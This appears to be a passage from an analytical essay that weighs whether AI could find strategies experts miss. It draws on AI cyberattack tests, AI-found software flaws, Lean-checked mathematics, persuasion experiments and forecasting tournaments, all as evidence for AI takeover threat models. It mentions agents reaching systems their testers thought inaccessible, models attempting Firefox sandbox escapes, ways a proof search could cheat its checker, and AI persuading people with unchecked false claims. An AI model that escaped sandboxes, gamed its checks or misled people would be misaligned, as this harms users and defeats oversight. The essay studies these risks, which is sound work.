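The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small and had no real users. The NCSC warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

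A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to protect from them at the start. This makes the result less impressive as an attack from outside, but it also means that the network's designers left a way in despite trying not to. In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems that their testers had assumed were inaccessible.

### Whether any of the flaws were new

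Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that Mozilla hadn't seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. SecurityWeek also quotes him doubting that future models will discover entirely new kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand. The examples so far support him. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg come from numbers that go beyond their expected range. The serious flaw in curl comes from using memory after releasing it, which Stenberg calls a classic problem. Engineers understood each flaw once somebody pointed it out, so none is a case of strong cognitive uncontainability.

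This is only limited evidence about future systems. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because an automatic tool can confirm them. A search that keeps only what an existing test recognises will mostly find known kinds of flaw, whatever else the software contains. Zero Energy allowed more variety, because the models could gain control of the network by any route. AISI called the models' work "original and experimental security research", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but behaviour that is new for a model may be routine for a human researcher.

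An attacker doesn't need a new kind of flaw. OpenBSD's developers knew that programs can mishandle very large numbers, but they didn't know which line of their own code did. AISI found something similar when it had models look for weaknesses in its own computer systems. For under £150, one model found a five-step route that would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI says that its engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and that a routine review would probably have missed it.

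People could have predicted that such flaws existed, because researchers had been finding old flaws in well-tested programs for decades. That record is the kind of independent evidence the argument's second premise needs, and it is much stronger for software than for molecular machinery. The speed of progress was harder to foresee. AISI was wrong about Zero Energy. Anthropic had written, a month before announcing Mythos Preview, that its best model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

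### When defenders run the same search

Developers could fix everything these systems found for Mozilla and curl, which made the software safer. UK government departments have begun to use the same approach. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that AI testing found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 departments.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Holley as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". A program that never changes does have a finite number of flaws, but programs keep changing. curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and any of them could introduce a new flaw. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as it arrives, and it says it has not yet found all the existing flaws.

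Defenders can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing independent searches. Suppose two searches find 40 flaws each. If 20 flaws are on both lists, each search has probably found about half of all the flaws, so there should be about 80 in total. If only two are on both lists, the estimated total is 800. But similar models tend to miss the same flaws, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

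Finding flaws is also no longer the slowest part of the work. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. The curl maintainers were so overloaded that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. In October they began handling less serious reports in public, hoping more people would help, although this gives attackers more time to use a flaw before a fix is ready. Stenberg says whenever curl announces new fixes, people use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Attackers can do this too, and anyone who hasn't installed the update is still exposed.

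Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers also think attackers could have the advantage for a while. The NCSC expects openly available models to match the Astra models' skill at attacking networks during 2027, so organisations that are slow to fix their software may not have long to catch up.

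### What a proof can rule out

A general barrier can remove a whole kind of flaw. Security researchers had repeatedly used changes to certain shared objects to escape from the restricted part of Firefox that displays web pages. Mozilla stopped fixing these cases one by one and made the objects unchangeable by default. Its logs later showed AI models trying the same kind of escape many times, and the change stopped them.

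Programming languages can provide a similar barrier. C relies on the programmer to use memory correctly, while Rust and other memory-safe languages prevent most memory errors automatically. By November 2026, curl's maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of them (17%). Programs in memory-safe languages may also need some sections without this protection, for example to communicate with hardware. Mythos Preview found a memory error in such a section of a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart in data centres.

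Formal verification can rule out much more, because a specification can cover any behaviour that people can define exactly. If the proof is correct, even a superintelligence could not find an input that makes the program break the specification. It would have to look for something the specification left out, a fault in the hardware, or a person willing to give away a password.

Such a proof is much more practical for a small component with one clear job than for a company's whole network, where somebody changes a setting every day. It would therefore help most where developers can make everything else depend on a few small components, such as the one that separates an AI system's programs from the rest of a computer. AI systems may also make these proofs easier to write, since a computer can check every step of a finished proof.

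## Open problems in mathematics: search with a reliable check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a computer checks step by step. A searcher with such a check can try any number of bad ideas without harm and still trust the one that passes. Mathematics is also a good place to see what experts overlook, because a proof needs only definitions and earlier theorems. When specialists fail to solve a problem for decades, the reason is rarely a lack of data.

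### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that reads a theorem and its proof in an exact formal language and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. For example, to prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and notes that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). In Lean, one has to state the claim using a definition of "even", obtain *m* and *n* from that definition, and justify the last step by citing a law of arithmetic already proved in Lean's library. A small core program called the kernel checks all this in the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

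The kernel can confirm only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A mathematician must still confirm that this statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A searcher could cheat by redefining a term so that the statement becomes trivial, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or switching off the kernel's check. Lean's developers wrote a program called Comparator to prevent this. It checks that a submission proves exactly the trusted statement using only Lean's three standard axioms, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again. A wrong proof can pass only if these programs have bugs.

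Putting a proof into Lean can be far more work than writing it on paper. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof was 18 pages but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

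Checking proofs without Lean takes a lot of expert time. In the First Proof project, four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs for ten research problems, and thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 submissions. Two or three of them read each submission. They would have to repeat this work for every new system.

### How AlphaEvolve uses a score

In some problems, the goal is to find an object, such as a better algorithm, and a program can score each attempt. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system for such problems, in May 2025. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following steps.

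1. It shows a language model some of the best programs so far.
2. The language model proposes changes to the code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. It stores the program if the score is good enough, along with some weaker but different ones.

Thompson's evolutionary algorithm worked in a similar way, but it varied its circuits by flipping random bits. A language model is trained on a great deal of code and mathematics, so its changes are much more likely to be useful.

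One of AlphaEvolve's results is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The method students learn takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when each entry is itself a 2-by-2 matrix, so applying it twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For complex numbers, nobody found a method that used fewer and could be reused in this way until AlphaEvolve did, 56 years later. Anyone can check its method by multiplying out the formulas.

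### What more attempts bought

AI companies usually announce the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail on. OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026 and acknowledged failing on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* complained that the company hadn't disclosed how many.

The next month, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published a test that does include the number of problems attempted. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Adamczewski and Bloom report the results for five AI models in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72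 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many of them with larger budgets.

| | One attempt each | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures solved | 2 of 68 (2.9%) | 5 of 68 (7.4%) |
| Total cost | About $20,000 | Over $220,000 |
| Cost per solved conjecture | About $10,000 | Over $44,000 |

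By Epoch AI's original figures, a run that cost eleven times as much as the first produced two and a half times as many solutions. The actual difference in cost was smaller, because Epoch AI had at first calculated Astra's costs using another model's prices. Failed attempts in the first run had used $545 to $572 each, which puts the cost of that run at around $36,000. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but the result didn't count because its $405 cost was over the limit.

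The extra attempts helped with only a few conjectures. Astra solved one on all six attempts, another on all four, and three more on some attempts but not others. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the rest. That is about three attempts per conjecture, which is too few to show that these conjectures are beyond Astra. If Astra had a 20% chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time.

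A new model seems to have made a bigger difference than more attempts by the old one. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI earlier that month. The model behind the release had begun training only on 28 August. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it spent on these conjectures, so costs can't be compared. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the pace of the model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians.

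### A short proof that experts had missed

One of Astra's five solutions proves the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which is about networks. In a network of friends, a tree is a connected pattern without loops, such as a chain of five people or one person with four friends. According to the conjecture, if a group of 100 people has more than 150 friendships, it contains every tree pattern of five people. For *n* people and patterns of *k* people, the threshold is (*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2 friendships.

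The threshold can't be any lower. If the 100 people form 25 groups of four, and each person is friends with exactly the other three people in their group, there are exactly 150 friendships but no connected pattern of five people. Mathematicians could easily prove the conjecture with a threshold twice as high, and they had proved the full version in many special cases.

Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. Everyone stands in a line, and we count the friends of the person at the front. Across all possible lines, each person is at the front equally often, so with *n* people and *m* friendships, the average count is 2*m* ÷ *n*, the average number of friends per person.

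A friend of the person at the front of the line is "early" if the people up to and including that friend don't yet contain the pattern with the front person in a chosen position. For example, if the pattern is one person with four friends and the front person has to be the one in the middle, the first three friends in line are early and the fourth completes the pattern, so no line has more than three early friends. For other patterns, some lines have more. Astra proved by induction, deriving each case from smaller ones, that the average over all lines is still at most *k* − 2.

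If the group doesn't contain the pattern at all, every friend is early. The average number of friends is then at most *k* − 2, so

2*m* ÷ *n* ≤ *k* − 2, and therefore *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n* ÷ 2

A group with more friendships than this must contain the pattern, as the conjecture says.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Counting in two ways and induction are among the first techniques students of the subject learn. The new idea was what to count. Judging by this sketch, a mathematician could have found the proof in the 1960s, but one could count an enormous number of things, and nobody had picked this one. Experts could follow the argument once they saw it, so it isn't a case of strong cognitive uncontainability. Astra found it in only one of three attempts, after 20 hours and for $363.

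Two of the other solutions contradicted Erdős's expectations. In 1931 he conjectured that sets of whole numbers with a certain property couldn't be too dense, and Astra constructed sets denser than his conjecture allowed. He and two colleagues also suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed, and Astra proved that it didn't. Experts who are confident that a claim is true may spend little time trying to refute it. Epoch AI's test accepted either a proof or a disproof.

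For two of the conjectures, Astra found what appear to be three different arguments each. Experts had therefore missed several workable strategies, which supports the argument's second premise more strongly than a single lucky find would.

Not every AI solution contains a new idea. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But Bloom considers one of Astra's five proofs so difficult that mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to what they already knew.

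### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents an AI-generated proof that such a flow can develop a singularity. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the solution as a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

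International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked together for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, or word fragments, on this problem alone. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put a proof into Lean.

*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it began after hearing rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on a related problem and had put their drafts into an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those drafts and says he got no answer. OpenAI has denied using their data or ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*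 (2026). Even without access to the drafts, a rumour helps a searcher, because it gives more reason to believe a solution exists and makes a huge search easier to justify.

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, although the Clay Institute had not accepted the proof. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages.

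In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof and the written proof don't match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of Lemma 8.6, where the written estimate is stronger than the one proved in Lean. The Lean check therefore strongly supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written proof, which people are trying to learn from, is correct. Hansen still thinks that the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

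### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every eleven problems. It isn't a success rate like Epoch AI's, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

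About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof when Infobae described the release in late November. For these, the main remaining doubt is whether the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims. People have to check the other 58% by reading the proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

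Experts have already found errors in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. The proof checker Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts because of problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, because experts need a long time to read hundreds of papers.

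OpenAI made three more claims on 26 October and published the model's work on two of them. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of another Clay Institute prize problem, until a committee of physicists is convinced that it is correct. One of the published results is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain hard problems. If the disproof holds, a limit that computer scientists widely believed in does not exist. That wouldn't mean that P and NP are the same, or that anyone has a faster method that is useful in practice. But people had assumed this limit without deriving it, and a bounded analysis that relies on such an assumption can fail if the assumption is false.

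### Planning without a proof assistant

Some researchers think that success in mathematics will carry over to other kinds of work. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes mathematical problems as a proxy for many reasoning and planning tasks. Astra's longest successful attempt in Epoch AI's runs took 84 hours, and a system that can keep an argument coherent for that long might do the same with a plan. These systems can also connect distant fields. Quanta Magazine reports that one AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Few human experts know many fields well, in mathematics or outside it. The newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the journalist Kevin Roose as saying that almost nobody is taking seriously the possibility that models will go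 through every other discipline in the same way.

Experts knew the techniques behind the Erdős–Sós proof but didn't think of combining them in this way for more than sixty years. That kind of failure isn't peculiar to mathematics, which is the best reason to expect some transfer to other fields. Strategists and engineers also face more combinations than they can consider, and they have usually had fewer people working on each problem.

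Yet mathematics gives a searcher several advantages that the world does not. Each of Epoch AI's conjectures is either true or false, and a model could submit a proof or a disproof. One of the two exists unless the axioms leave the question undecided, though it may be far too long for anyone to find. In the probability model, *q* is therefore close to 100%. An agent that wants to take over a country has no such assurance that any plan would work.

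A system searching for a long proof can also have Lean check each part before building on it. Without such checks, small errors add up, as in the 32-step attack on a simulated network. Reasoning for 84 hours is much less useful when the first mistake may go unnoticed until the end. Astra's 172 failed attempts also cost only money, and they alerted nobody and didn't make the next attempt harder.

Somebody could try to write a plan in a formal language and prove that it works, but the proof would apply only to the formal description. The mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof shows that a formal version can easily differ from what people think it says, even in pure mathematics. A description of the world would also have to include facts that nobody can derive from axioms, such as whether a guard will be on duty or a supplier will deliver.

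Finding the right problem may also be harder to automate. Bloom gave the models 68 precise questions that mathematicians had spent decades refining. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statements is often much harder than proving them. But several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this.

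This probably carries over to some parts of a plan better than others. An agent can test an attack on a copy of a program or prove a theorem about a cipher without touching the outside world. One of OpenAI's August results bears on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data, although nobody has reported that it breaks any of them. In these areas, a reliable check lets an agent use more computing power to find plans it can trust, but it has no comparable check for the parts that depend on how people will respond.

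## Persuading people and forecasting politics: predicted ceilings

A large plan nearly always depends on other people, so an agent has to predict what they will do and sometimes change their minds. Yudkowsky expects human psychology to allow many strategies that nobody has found yet. Many critics instead expect a low skill ceiling, meaning that the best human strategists, persuaders and forecasters are already close to the best that any agent could be. A few critics have predicted where the ceiling is, and researchers have begun to test those predictions.

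### Why strategy might gain little from intelligence

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued for such a ceiling in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept that AI will become far better than people in many fields, but they don't expect it to have a large advantage in long-term strategy.

1. People can judge some work as soon as somebody finishes it. Engineers can check the design of a bridge before anyone builds it. Nobody can judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has followed it.
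2. An AI can be extremely useful even if it only does work that people can judge quickly, such as designing bridges or writing software. Barak and Edelman call this short-term AI.
3. An AI that wanted to take over the world would need a strategy lasting years. Its opponents would be people with short-term AI to help them, not people on their own.
4. The further ahead anyone looks, the more the outcome depends on chance and on the decisions of many other people. Beyond some point, even a very sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb.
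5. Extra intelligence therefore adds little to long-term strategy, and people with short-term AI could keep up.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard for a system to learn by trial and error. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a plan of 1,000 actions succeeds only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system has almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which nobody can do in the real world.

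Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance test. Doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 6.7, and members of parliament 6.4. The executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that processing information quickly isn't the key to leadership, because if it were, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population.

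But in the same data, the average for chief executives rose with company size, from 5.8 in companies with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in those with 25 to 249 and 6.7 in the largest. Bigger companies may attract abler applicants, but the pattern doesn't suggest that intelligence matters less as decisions get bigger. A comparison among people is also weak evidence about an agent far outside the human range.

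One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every elaborate strategy fails. Another said they had the professions reversed, because mathematicians can follow a programme for decades while many executives think mainly about the next quarter.

A long-term plan also doesn't have to be fixed in advance. An agent that revises its plan every month needs good forecasts for about a month, plus a general idea of what will be useful later, such as money or allies. Small advantages can then add up. If an agent has a 55% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests, it wins more than half of them about 82% of the time. People with short-term AI can revise their plans too, so the outcome depends on whether they can match the agent in each contest, which is easier to test than a ten-year strategy.

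### Two predictions about trained humans

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections (quoted in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil). They add that this holds particularly for teams, and especially if the teams have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

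These qualifications make the predictions hard to refute. To refute the first, an AI would have to do more than match trained forecasters or beat only individuals or amateurs. To refute the second, it would have to get people to do something that harmed them, not just change their opinions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, but the evidence so far is more mixed.

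### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging typed messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured every persuader's effect against that group.

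The researchers made the contest as favourable to the humans as they could. They selected the most persuasive of 1,154 ordinary people through a tournament. They also recruited 56 debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

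| Persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion didn't improve by a statistically significant amount.

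In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £820,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

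The results are strong evidence against one form of the low-ceiling view, which takes the narrow range of human ability as a sign that people are near the limit. World-class debaters with weeks of preparation did only a few points better than random members of the public, but the AI did much better than all of them. Its estimated effect was 13.9 points, compared with 9.9 for the best of the 275 people in the first two experiments. Without the AI's result, the small differences among people might have seemed to support Barak and Edelman, who were sceptical that intelligence helps much with social manipulation and pointed out how hard it is to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy. The AI's result also weakens the inference from the Swedish test scores, because it shows that a narrow human range doesn't reveal where the limit is.

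The experiments used only text, which favors the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better face to face, or with somebody who already knows and trusts them. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also be harder to beat than debaters.

### What did the persuading

The AI won with a strategy that the researchers gave it, not with a trick that the debaters had missed. The strategy was to provide a lot of relevant information, which is what debaters train to do. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and others had found that this was the most effective approach and that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was.

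The coached debaters could do this too, but not as fast as the AI. Their average message was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's was 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the debaters disappeared.

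Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That is a correlation, and the speed limit changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves made the groups more persuasive. A longer list might contain the one argument a particular person cares about, or it might just make the case look strong. The claims didn't have to be true. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well than the total number did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

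The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had mainly used stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

Barak and Edelman could reply that the AI was no better than the debaters at equal speed, so its intelligence gave it no advantage. But they describe the main potential advantage of AI as the ability to process large amounts of information quickly, and in these experiments that ability was enough for the AI to outperform the debaters. The models that tied with the debaters at human speed also date from 2025 or earlier, and a superintelligence might choose its 50 words better.

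The experiments support Yudkowsky's side less than the size of the lead suggests. They don't reveal any unknown way to persuade people, because the AI was following instructions to use a known one. To look for new ways, a system would need to try different approaches on many people and learn which ones worked. Records of conversations labelled with their effects would help. AISI, which supported the research, doesn't share most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

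### Persuading people to harm themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion remains untested. Changing one's mind about a policy isn't acting against one's own interest. Donating part of a £1 bonus to charity does cost something, but people may be glad to give, and they could lose at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues say that the results may differ when more is at stake.

They also cite studies in which chatbots led people to adopt conspiracy theories or buy things. These outcomes are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind because they can be bad for a person. But a direct test would have to compare how well an AI and trained humans, perhaps professional fraudsters, could get people to do something that left them clearly worse off. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve such a test with large stakes. Evidence may instead come from actual fraud, where nobody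 controls the comparison.

In one result, people who listened to an AI couldn't reliably tell its false claims from its true ones. This suggests that people's interests limit an AI's power less than one might hope. Someone who is wrong about the facts can harm themselves while believing that they are acting in their own interest, so a persuader that can mislead them doesn't have to overcome their self-interest.

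### AI against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly asks AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, the same questions about future events. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament included questions about how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, mostly by taking the median, did the same for the Pros, and scored the two teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

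| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead for the Pros in the last season that is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). The further narrowing since the spring could easily be luck as well, but the bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was much larger. Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the spring, and four of them did in the summer.

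The Metaculus Cup is a more open competition, with hundreds of human and AI entrants. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th out of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that an AI from Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 5 September 2026, an AI won for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

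Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, while the cup was still running. It compares such results to those of exhibition matches. Hundreds of people and bots enter, not all the best human forecasters take part, and the winner has probably been lucky as well as good. The places alone also don't show how large the winner's lead was.

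The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat four companies that had together raised more than $15 million. Since one person needed so little time and money, the bot's success probably came more from the underlying language models than from any special forecasting method.

The bots also use familiar methods. Telling the Future says their main advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A human forecaster often wouldn't have time for such research and would have to guess. As with the debaters, the AI gains by doing more of what experts already know they should do.

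Developers can also give a bot only the information that was available before a past event, ask it for a forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened. They can then change its instructions and try again. People can't forget what they know, so they can't practise this way.

### The dispute over superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's own test. The institute's earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated the trend and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Metaculus (2026) had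 projected that AI would pass its Pro forecasters by the middle of 2027. Simple extrapolation has predicted AI's progress in forecasting better than general arguments about what AI can't do.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a financial interest, but its main objection is sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare new AI systems with old human forecasts. Those superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss their forecasts do consistently better than individuals.

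Another objection is that forecasters can copy the market. Half the questions on the test come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the current market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether they improved on that price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The leading AI system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would count as significantly better than the price if it were the only entry tested. Without the price, the institute's own basic models did little better than answering 50% to every question.

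AI has caught up with very good human forecasters over a few months, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still stands. Their prediction is also about geopolitical events, while these tournaments mix politics with oil prices, car deliveries and disease outbreaks. Ninety-nine shared questions in a season are too few to support many conclusions about elections alone.

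AI systems might now stop improving, as expected if human experts were already near the ceiling, or they might surpass the experts, as chess engines did. Two seasons of near-equality are consistent with either outcome. Telling the Future suggests that further progress is more likely, because some of the bots' weaknesses look easy to fix, such as not always being able to read web pages that people can.

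The tournaments also bear on Barak and Edelman's claim that people with AI tools could keep up. Many of the best human forecasters already use AI for research, so the human side partly consists of the kind of team they described, and in late 2026 it was just about level with the AI side. An example in their own essay suggests this might not last. Teams of humans and chess engines used to beat engines playing alone, but such tournaments have faded since AlphaZero, presumably because the humans no longer added anything.

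Some evidence counts against their claim that skill matters less at longer range. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and others, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge events 60 days away. Forecasts still got worse with distance, but skill kept them useful much further ahead.

### From one conversation to a society

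The effect of even a very persuasive conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

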